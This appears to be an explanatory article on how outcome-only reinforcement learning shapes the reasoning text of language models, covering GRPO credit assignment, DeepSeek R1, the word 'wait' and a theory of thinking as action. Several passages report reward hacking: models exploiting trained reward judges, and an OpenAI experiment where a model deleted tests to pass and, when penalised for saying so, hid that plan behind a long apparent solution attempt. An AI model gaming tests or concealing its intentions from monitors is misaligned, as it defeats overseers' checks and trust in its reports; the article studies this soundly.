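# How Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning Changes the Role of Reasoning Tokens

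## From next-word prediction to models trained on final answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes text, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives its answer. The text resembles a person's working notes, with equations, trial cases, doubts about results and fresh starts. Developers produce such models mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer, and developers supply no examples of what the text before it should look like.

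Language models first learn to write by predicting what comes next in existing text. After reinforcement learning has changed them, are the words before the answer still predictions, or are they more like moves in a game? The question is partly philosophical, but the answer depends on how the models produce text and what training changes.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability, "sofa" a lower one and "therefore" almost none.

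These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts the scale at trillions of tokens and points out that each one counts equally, whatever its quality. A model with only this training is called a base model. It is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because in text such as exam papers one question often follows another.

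A list of probabilities is not yet a word, so a program around the model has to pick one token. It can take the most probable one, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the whole. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

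$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is everything in front of the model at step $k$ (the user's question plus whatever the model has written so far), $\mathcal{M}(S_k)$ is the one new token, and $\oplus$ means joining it on at the end.

The model's output becomes part of its input. If it writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation, it cannot delete the word, and it then predicts what comes next in a text where "wait" has just appeared, which in most writing is a doubt or a correction. Because sampling is random, sixteen runs of the same model on the same hard problem may produce sixteen different attempts, some right and some wrong. Reinforcement learning needs this variation because it works by comparing attempts.

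### Step-by-step answers from a prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that they could get a language model to reason at length without further training. They preceded each question with eight worked examples whose intermediate steps were written out in ordinary sentences. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Models well below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical steps.

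The Google team also tested why the steps helped. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or gave its answer before the steps, it did about as well as with no steps. For these models and problems, the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and began the answer with "Let's think step by step". They then used a second prompt to extract the final answer from what the model had written. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on another arithmetic set, comes from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the PaLM result is better evidence of what next-token prediction provides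 by itself. The same prompt lowered the instruction-trained model's accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%.

These five words most likely have this effect because existing text is full of worked solutions, and phrases like this often come before them. If so, the model writes out its reasoning because the prompt resembles passages where people write out theirs.

### Marking the answer or marking the steps

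Prompting brings out what pretraining has left in the model. To go further, developers have to train the model on problems, and then they must decide what earns a score. An outcome reward looks only at the final answer. A step reward, which most papers call a process reward, adds up marks for the individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two in terms that come down to

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer is correct}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

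The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, give a problem that can illustrate the difference between outcome and step rewards: a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator; find the numerator. A correct solution writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, gets 5x = 6x − 14 and ends with 14. If a second attempt makes two errors that cancel out and also ends with 14, an outcome reward gives both attempts full marks, while a step reward penalizes the second at its first error. If a third attempt is correct until the last line, where it miscopies the result as 41, an outcome reward gives it no credit, even for the correct steps. In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with correct answers and found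 that only two had reached them by coincidence.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model becomes a better judge of solutions when it is trained on marks for each step or only on whether the final answer is correct. For the first kind of training, human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team then had each judge pick the best of many attempts by a third model. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, the judge trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the judge trained on final answers. The two judges were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment without that flaw also favoured training on steps. The team did not use either judge to train the model that wrote the solutions.

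Outcome rewards have become the usual choice for training the model that writes the solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check) states that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on outcomes alone, though it says this as background and gives no count. An obvious reason for using outcomes is that they take less work to mark. A program can compare a number with the known answer or run code against tests, whereas marking steps takes people or another model. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, a single mark at the end does not reveal which step earned it. Every step in a successful attempt shares the credit, including steps that contributed nothing.

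### From o1 to the open recipes of 2026

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1. The company explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its "chain of thought", the common name for the text before the answer. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also reported that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison suggested thinking of the new models as an extension of the "think step by step" trick. That description fits the models' output, but the training was new. OpenAI did not state what the reward scored, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, so outsiders could learn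 little from o1 about how a pure outcome reward affects text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much more open account of its training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no worked solutions to copy. It was prompted with a short template to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It made 16 attempts at each question, and a rule-based program checked the results. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its attempts grew steadily longer. DeepSeek did not use trained models to judge the answers or steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale reinforcement learning.

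R1-Zero was rewarded, with equal weight, for giving the correct answer and for keeping to the required format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

R1, the more polished of the two models, is a less clean example of training on final answers. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarded it for keeping to one language, and late in training used a safety judge to score the whole response, including the reasoning. In a process called distillation, DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions written by an intermediate version of R1. These models also write long reasoning, but they learned to do so by next-token prediction on text that a reward had already shaped.

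Other developers then adopted the recipe. In later revisions of their survey, Wang and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a core stage of training alongside pretraining. The makers of two open model families, OLMo-3 and MiMo, released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was. By October 2026, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could trace a single word through the training histories of such open models.

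### The case of "wait"

An intermediate version of R1-Zero, working on an equation with nested square roots, squared both sides, expanded the result and then wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. By DeepSeek's count, the word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000 of 10,400.

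When a base model writes "wait, let me check" halfway through a solution, it does so because people write that in similar places, and pretraining made those tokens more likely there. We can judge how good a prediction they are by looking at how similar real texts continue.

R1-Zero may write "wait" for a different reason. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem. Five contain "wait" followed by a recheck, and four of those five end correctly, while only three of the other eleven do. Training makes the tokens of correct attempts more probable, so the probability of "wait" rises. The scoring uses no human text. This "wait" could be a prediction, a step towards a goal, or both. In both models, a network computes probabilities and a program draws a token. But "wait" is probable in the base model because of what people wrote, and in the reward-trained model at least partly because of how earlier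 attempts turned out.

Levy and colleagues call the tokens before the answer reasoning tokens when discussing their role in the computation, and reasoning text when discussing how a person reads them as English. A reader takes "wait" as an expression of doubt, but it is also one more token in the input, and experiments are needed to determine how it affects later tokens. The answer has to make sense to the user. Levy and colleagues argue that when training scores only the answer, the tokens before it don't have to make sense and need only contribute to the result.

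The two histories are less distinct in practice than in the example. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that reinforcement learning almost never introduces "wait" into a model whose base lacked it, although some training recipes make it much more frequent where the base model already used it. A reward-trained model's "wait" therefore usually comes from its base model. The base model may in turn have learned it from text written by other models rather than by people. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Because an outcome reward spreads credit over the whole attempt, a rise in the word's frequency also does not prove that the word helped.

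The role of "wait" also depends on when the model writes it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer during the reasoning and finds that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, "wait" tends to extend the reasoning or introduce an alternative, and could well help the model reach the answer. After the jump, the model has generally reached its solution and is checking or summarizing it. A "wait" at that point can hardly have helped the model find the solution, though the same habit might catch an error on another problem.

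There is also some evidence from inside a network. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies a small set of internal features in one of DeepSeek's distilled models that raise or lower the chance of "wait". Intervening on these features also changes the kind of reasoning that follows, such as whether the model restarts from the beginning, recalls prior knowledge or double-checks. In this model, at least, the word is therefore connected to features that affect how the reasoning proceeds. However, because the model is distilled, it learned to produce "wait" through ordinary next-word prediction, using text written by a model that had been rewarded for its answers.

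## What pretraining and outcome reward each ask of a token

Pretraining provides a correct token for every position in a text, while an outcome reward provides only a score for the finished attempt, so they change a token's probability in different ways.

### A right token at every position

During pretraining, a program takes a passage and, at each position, reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. It combines the results into the cross-entropy loss:

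$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "The cat sat on the", that position adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Training changes the parameters to lower the average.

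The next token in this passage is "mat", so the loss here falls only if the model makes "mat" more probable, which leaves less probability for every other token, including "sofa", even though "sofa" would also have made a good sentence. Other passages do continue with "sofa", and over the whole corpus the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context.

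Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss to train a model to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* says one reason for skipping this step with R1-Zero was that solutions written by people often omit the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

### One score for the whole attempt

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe text generation as a series of decisions about which token to add next. Nothing in this description marks any token as correct. Training tries to raise the average reward, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that this average rises fastest:

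$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $o_t$ is the token the model sampled at step $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would make that token more probable. It is weighted by the advantage $A$, which is how much better the attempt scored than other attempts at the same problem. Training makes every token in the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

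*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes reinforcement learning and imitation with a single formula. Both multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by a coefficient and add up the results. In imitation, the tokens come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning, the model generates the tokens and the coefficient depends on the reward.

Pretraining has no counterpart to a negative coefficient. If an attempt ends with the wrong answer 41, training makes "41" less probable at that point, along with the rest of the attempt, but doesn't indicate which token would have been correct. The model can learn that only if another attempt gets the answer right.

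### Four attempts at one problem

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for R1-Zero and R1. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in an attempt. These estimates let PPO give different tokens in an attempt different advantages. But *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the estimates are especially hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO has no second network and instead compares attempts with one another.

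Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_1 = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = +1.73, \qquad A_2 = A_3 = A_4 = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

Every token of the first attempt now has an advantage of +1.73, and every token of the other three has −0.58. If the first attempt contains the substitution that solves the problem, a remark about how neat the problem is and two restatements of the question, all of those tokens get +1.73. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage whenever the reward comes only at the end. GRPO therefore scores good attempts above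 bad ones without separating the tokens that helped from those that didn't.

The four advantages add up to zero. If all four attempts open with an idle token such as "Okay", that token gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and its probability barely changes. The remark about the neat problem appears only in the correct attempt, so nothing offsets its +1.73.

When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem than older methods use, because an attempt's advantage is defined only relative to its group.

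The full algorithm also limits how much credit a token can get for a change in its probability between one batch of attempts and the next, and many versions add a KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy away from a reference model. The original version also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues point out that each token of a wrong attempt 1,000 tokens long therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong attempt of 100 tokens. They suggest that this partly explains why R1-Zero's attempts grew longer. That is hard to settle because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole attempt and shows no division by length.

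Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. For instance, if one attempt in sixteen succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. Their own version drops both divisions. In the example above, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25, and every token in an attempt would still get the same value.

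### The word "check" under each signal

A toy example shows how differently pretraining and outcome reward can treat the same token. Suppose that 10% of the worked solutions in a corpus open with the word "check" and that a base model has learned to match that rate. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems when it opens with "check" and 40% when it doesn't. Let $q$ be the probability that the model opens with "check".

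Under cross-entropy, the average loss at the first position is

$$-0.1\log q - 0.9\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.1$. More training on the same corpus leaves the rate at 10%. The success rates of 80% and 40% do not appear in the loss at all.

The expected reward is

$$J(q) = 0.8q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.4q$$

which rises all the way to $q = 1$. The corpus frequency doesn't appear here. It only decides where $q$ starts.

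A network doesn't set $q$ directly. It computes an internal score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a choice between "check" and everything else, cross-entropy pushes the score for "check" by $0.1 - q$, and the expected reward pushes it by $0.4q(1-q)$:

| Current probability of "check" | Push from cross-entropy | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.09 | +0.004 |
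| 10% | 0 | +0.036 |
| 50% | −0.40 | +0.100 |
| 90% | −0.80 | +0.036 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only the signs and the changes down each column are meaningful. Cross-entropy pulls the rate back to 10% from either side. Reward always pushes the rate up, but the push nearly vanishes when "check" is rare, because the model rarely samples that opening and so rarely gets rewarded for it. Training on text can teach a model a word it would never have produced, but reward can only favour something it already produces now and then. Liu and colleagues make the same point about whole solutions, noting that reinforcement learning has no signal to improve a base model that can't reach a correct answer even once.

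These pushes are averages over very many attempts. When 10% of attempts open with "check", about two-thirds of groups of four contain no such attempt. One "check" attempt in five fails, and if another attempt in its group succeeds, that group makes "check" less probable. The word still becomes more probable because, averaged over many groups, attempts that open with it score 0.36 above the overall success rate of 0.44, while the others score 0.04 below it.

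### Why useless tokens survive

The toy case holds the success rates fixed, but training changes them. The model may learn to solve the same problems without the opening, so that it succeeds 80% of the time either way. The expected reward is then 0.8 whatever $q$ is. If the probability of "check" has reached 70% by then, reward no longer pushes it up or down, and it stays at around 70% even though the opening has stopped helping.

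The online post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls such leftovers vestigial, after organs that have lost their use. Its main example is a task from Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model reads a loan application, writes an analysis and then approves or rejects the loan. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. At first the model approves some Canadians by chance, after an analysis that may not mention nationality, and training reinforces that analysis together with the answer. Meanwhile the network learns to use nationality directly when it writes its decision. After that, neither mentioning nationality nor dropping the rest of the analysis increases the reward. The trained model followed the rule without stating it and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead.

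Arditi then tested whether the trained model needed its analysis. With the analysis, its decisions followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. When he forced it to decide immediately, they followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if he also changed the instructions to stop asking for an analysis. The post attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format. Rewording the instructions recovered about eight points, which suggests that format matters, but 18 points is still a lot to explain that way. If approvals and rejections are about equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so the model may have needed the analysis for a fair number of applications.

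Another hidden rule in the same task was to approve applicants whose net income was below zero. A base model that mentions income will usually count a high income in the applicant's favour, which leads to the wrong decision under this rule. Attempts that ignored income or played it down did better, so training reinforced them. Contrary to the post's claim, such text seems to have helped the model early in training, since an analysis of the applicant's master's degree at least kept a misleading argument about income out of the text. If the network later learned the hidden rule, the analysis would have become useless, because mentioning income would no longer have led to the wrong decision.

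Shared credit only partly explains why these tokens survive. Even if training could measure exactly what each token contributed, a useless token would get an advantage of zero, which would not remove it. Shared credit also lets useless tokens spread, because a remark in a lucky attempt gets the full advantage of +1.73. The same parameters produce the model's text on other problems, so the remark may become more common there too.

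To remove useless tokens, developers need to penalize length. One commenter on the post expected most vestigial reasoning to disappear under purely outcome-based training with a strong length penalty, and the post's author agreed that a penalty would probably work. But a length penalty makes the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. The author thought it would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all in the loan task. R1-Zero had only a weak penalty of this kind. Each attempt was limited to 32,768 tokens (65,536 late in training), and the model received no reward if it reached the limit before answering.

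The post applies the same idea to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When only outcomes were rewarded, the model wrote a short, open plan to delete the tests. When OpenAI also penalized it for mentioning the trick, it wrote a long apparent attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests after barely hinting at the plan. The author speculates that the base model had tended to give up and delete the tests only after a long, honest attempt, and that the penalty eliminated attempts that announced the deletion but left the long lead-up because nothing penalized it. The experiment is less direct evidence about outcome rewards than the loan task, because here the score also depended on the reasoning.

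### Tokens selected for their effect

There is a good argument for describing reasoning tokens as selected for their effect on later computation. A pure outcome reward depends only on the answer, so a token before the answer can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes after it. The program also draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the attempts that branch at a given point form something like a randomized trial. If attempts that continue with "check" succeed more often than those that don't, the difference is due to "check" and what usually follows it.

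The mathematics supports this on average. In the derivation by Mishra and colleagues, the exact policy gradient weights each token by its own advantage, which is the expected reward after that token minus the expected reward just before it. The shared score of a whole attempt is a noisy estimate of this advantage. Over enough attempts, training reinforces useful tokens and gives useless ones no net reinforcement, though a single update is not enough to tell them apart.

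The less a token affects the chance of success, the more attempts it takes to detect its effect. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence takes about ten attempts of each kind, while distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 20,000 of each. DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, but these were spread over many problems and ran to thousands of tokens each, and long passages of reasoning almost never repeat word for word. Training can therefore pick up the effect of a habit that recurs in many attempts, such as rechecking a calculation, but hardly the effect of one particular "so" in one particular solution.

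Individual tokens, not just filler, get credit or blame for results they did not affect. *TACO* (2026), which deals with models that write and run code as part of an answer, describes how GRPO reinforces code that contributed nothing when the attempt ends correctly, and penalizes a correct step when a later one spoils the answer. Adding more rewards can make this worse. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The query earns enough from the other rewards that training reinforces all of it, including the wrong column.

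So selection acts on whole attempts, and it favours a token only on average, through the attempts in which similar tokens appear. "Selected for its effect" fairly describes a frequent habit that makes a real difference to the success rate. Saying this of a single token in a particular text is a guess, since the token may equally have been reinforced only because it appeared in a successful attempt.

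Mishra and colleagues go further and suggest that GRPO teaches a model successful solutions as whole templates. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that an update based on eight attempts changed the parameters along only about two independent directions, out of a possible seven. This is consistent with their suggestion, but they did not test whether the model had learned templates.

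Several groups are trying to assign credit more precisely. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO in which a trained judge scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. In DeepSeek's comparison, this did better than scoring outcomes alone. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes methods that keep the shared advantage and add a separate term for each token, raising the credit of steps that seem to improve the chance of success. The method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the model over its own response twice, once with the information used to score it and once without, and gives most of the credit to tokens where the two sets of predictions differ. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) varies only the size of each token's weight. The attempt's result still determines the sign, so a token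 that contributes nothing to a correct attempt still gets positive credit.

### How DeepSeek mixed the signals in R1

R1-Zero comes close to pure outcome training. For R1, the model that DeepSeek meant people to use, the company alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model:

| Stage of R1's training | Source of the text | What sets a token's weight | AIME score afterwards |
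|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example traces | Correct attempts by R1-Zero, after rewriting | The same for every token | 59.0% |
| First reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | The attempt's advantage, from answer, format and language | 74.0% |
| Imitation of filtered outputs | Correct attempts from the previous stage, plus other examples | The same for every token | 78.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | The attempt's advantage, from the same rewards plus trained judges | 79.8% |

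To make the example traces, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each of a few thousand problems from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The rewriting also changed the pronouns, because DeepSeek thought users would find "I" more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. When R1 writes "I should check this", it probably uses "I" more because it is imitating the examples than because the word affects the answer.

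Training the base model to imitate a few thousand rewritten traces closed most of the gap to R1-Zero's score of 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This reward is an exception to the rule that a reasoning token can affect the score only through what comes after it, since an English word in an English solution raises the score directly. Small differences in this reward can also produce large advantages. Suppose that four attempts are all correct and well formatted, and that three are entirely in English while the fourth is 90% English. Language alone then determines the advantages. GRPO divides by the very small standard deviation, which gives the three English attempts +0.58 each and the fourth −1.73,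 the same size as the advantage of the only correct solution in the earlier example. Every token of the fourth attempt receives that penalty, including its English words and the step that solved the problem.

DeepSeek then sampled many attempts from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation. Training on them used ordinary cross-entropy, with a target token at every position, but the reasoning examples that supplied those targets had been selected partly by whether they were correct.

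In the "check" case, 10 out of 100 attempts open with "check" and 8 of those are correct, while 36 of the other 90 are correct. Such filtering keeps the 44 correct attempts, 8 of which open with "check". A model that imitates this set perfectly would open with "check" 18% of the time instead of 10%, and a second round of sampling and filtering would raise that to 31%. Imitation therefore makes "check" more likely, as a reward would, without using advantages or penalizing failed attempts.

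The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used trained reward models for general requests only in the final 400, because the model being trained began to exploit them when this phase ran longer. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary shown to the user. The safety reward model also scored the reasoning, so for requests sent to it, the content of a reasoning token could raise or lower the reward regardless of its effect on the answer.

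## Thinking as an action that earns no reward itself

A model trained on outcome rewards receives no reward for a line of reasoning itself, which only changes what the model writes next and delays the answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) use a small mathematical model to explain why training on reward would ever favour reasoning. Their analysis applies to any agent that can pause before acting. "Model-free" means that the agent learns from rewards alone and does not plan ahead with a model of how its surroundings will respond.

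### A decision process with thoughts in it

The usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor is usually a little below 1 and shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps is worth 0.81. The value of a state, $v$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy.

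Hanna and Corrado add a set of thought states and a set of thought actions. At each step the agent takes either an environment action or a thought action, with these effects:

| | Environment action | Thought action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Changes | Stays the same |
| Thought state | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reward | Set by the task | 0 |

The agent chooses actions based on both the environment state and its thought state, so it may act differently in the same environment state when its thought state differs. If the thought state is fixed, the agent follows an ordinary policy. An agent with two thought states therefore contains two policies, and a thought action switches between them.

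The analysis also assumes that a given thought action always has the same effect, that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state, and that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent facing a penalty could gain by thinking forever to postpone it.

To fit language generation into this scheme, Hanna and Corrado divide the tokens by whether they affect the score. The environment state is the question plus the tokens that count as part of the answer, and the thought state is everything else the model has written. For R1-Zero, the thought state is the text between the reasoning tags. With the "think step by step" prompt, it is the text that the answer-extracting program discards. For example, writing the number 14 is a thought action in the working and an environment action in the answer. The model may draw a token at random, but adding that token to the text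 always produces the same new text, so the assumption about fixed effects holds.

The scheme fits best when only the outcome is rewarded. Under its definition, R1's language and safety rewards make reasoning tokens partly environment actions. The scheme also discounts later rewards, whereas R1-Zero earned the same reward for a correct answer however late it came within the length limit.

### Why the best policy never thinks

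Hanna and Corrado prove by contradiction that an optimal policy in such a process takes no thought actions. Suppose an optimal policy takes a thought action in environment state $s$ and thought state $\tau$.

1. It can't go on thinking forever, because it would then earn nothing, and some reward is within reach. After some number $k$ of thought actions it must arrive at a thought state $\tilde\tau$ in which it acts.
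2. Those $k$ steps earned nothing and left the environment as it was. The only thing they did to the reward was delay it, so $v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$.
3. Another policy could skip the thoughts and follow, from the start, the course of action that the first policy follows from $\tilde\tau$. Its value would be $v(s,\tilde\tau)$, which is higher because $\gamma^k$ is less than 1.
4. The first policy was therefore not optimal.

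With $\gamma = 0.9$, two thoughts cost 19% of the value.

Step 3 requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma = 1$, the two policies have the same value, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages thinking. Useless tokens persisted in the toy "check" example for the same reason.

Step 3 also assumes that the agent can act well without thinking first. The proof treats a policy as a table that can assign any action to any state. By that standard, the best policy for 37 × 48 is to write 1776 immediately, but someone who needs pencil and paper to work out the product cannot follow that policy.

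### When training selects a thought

If the best policy never thinks, thinking has to arise during training, before the policy becomes optimal. Hanna and Corrado study this with policy iteration, an idealized form of training that repeats two steps. It first computes the value of every state under the current policy. Then, in each state, it switches to the single action that would be best if the agent returned to the old policy afterwards. The policy gradient uses samples instead of exact values, but Hanna and Corrado regard essentially all model-free methods as versions of policy iteration.

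Their Theorem 5 states that if the current policy takes an environment action in $(s,\tau)$ and the improvement step replaces it with a thought action that leads to thought state $\tau'$, then the current policy must have a higher value from $\tau'$ than from $\tau$.

The proof is short. A thought action earns nothing, costs one step of delay, and hands over to the old policy in the new thought state, so it is worth $\gamma\, v(s,\tau')$. The improvement step picks it only if it beats every environment action, including the one that the old policy was taking, which is worth $v(s,\tau)$. Therefore

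$$v(s,\tau) < \gamma\, v(s,\tau') < v(s,\tau')$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new thought state has to be at least 11% better to make up for the delay. Even then, training may not select the thought, because another environment action may be better. If the improvement step selects several thoughts in a row, each has to improve on the one before, and the agent should stop thinking when another thought would gain less than the delay loses.

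According to the theorem, thinking can help only if the policy that training starts from already acts better in some thought states than in others. A related result covers agents that must find rewards by trial and error. Suppose an agent has at least a 1% chance of reaching its goal without thinking, at least a 20% chance from a better thought state, and at least a 10% chance of trying the thought that leads there. Thinking first then guarantees at least a 2% chance, compared with 1% without thinking, so the theory predicts easier learning. If the agent tries the thought only 1% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.2%, which is lower than the guarantee without thinking.

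### Thinking that appears and then vanishes

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theory with a corridor of ten cells and a goal at the right end. The agent has two thought states. Under its initial policy, the agent always moves left, away from the goal, in one state and always moves right in the other.

Suppose an agent is three steps from the goal, in the bad thought state, and the step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1. If the agent steps right once, it then walks back under the old policy, so the step is worth nothing. If it switches thought state instead, it walks to the goal under the old policy, which is worth 0.729 after discounting for the delay. The first round of improvement therefore selects the thought, because switching thought state changes every later move and not just one.

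In the cell next to the goal, a step right earns the reward immediately, so the agent learns to take it without thinking. In the next round, walking directly from the cell two steps away is worth 0.9, against 0.81 for thinking first, so the agent learns to walk directly from there too. This continues back along the corridor. After four rounds, the agent walks straight to the goal from nearby cells but still thinks first in distant ones, and after ten it has stopped thinking.

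### Partial sums and a gridworld

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition in Theorem 5 by giving eleven of them sums of five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. They used accuracy to estimate value. In the "thinking" condition, they wrote the running totals 8599, 13536 and 20018 into the prompt, so the model only had to add 6850 to the last one. No model got more than 7.2% right without the totals, and all eleven improved with them. Qwen2.5-7B went from about 5% to 96%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 0.9% to 95%. Tulu-2-7B gained the least, rising from 0.3% to 28.5%.

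This confirms that the models do much better from a thought state that contains the partial sums. The researchers supplied the correct sums, so the experiment does not show that the models would reach that state unaided. Each total also takes several tokens to write, and the experiment compares only the beginning and end of that sequence, so it does not show whether a half-written total already helps. Hanna and Corrado did not run reinforcement learning on the language models, so it remains a prediction that training would reinforce this kind of thinking.

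One experiment used a much smaller agent, which moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player that occasionally announced A and headed for the lower right corner, or announced B and headed for the upper left. The agent learned to wander between the two corners, and its own letters affected where it went next. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on a new task, labelled C, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. It earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

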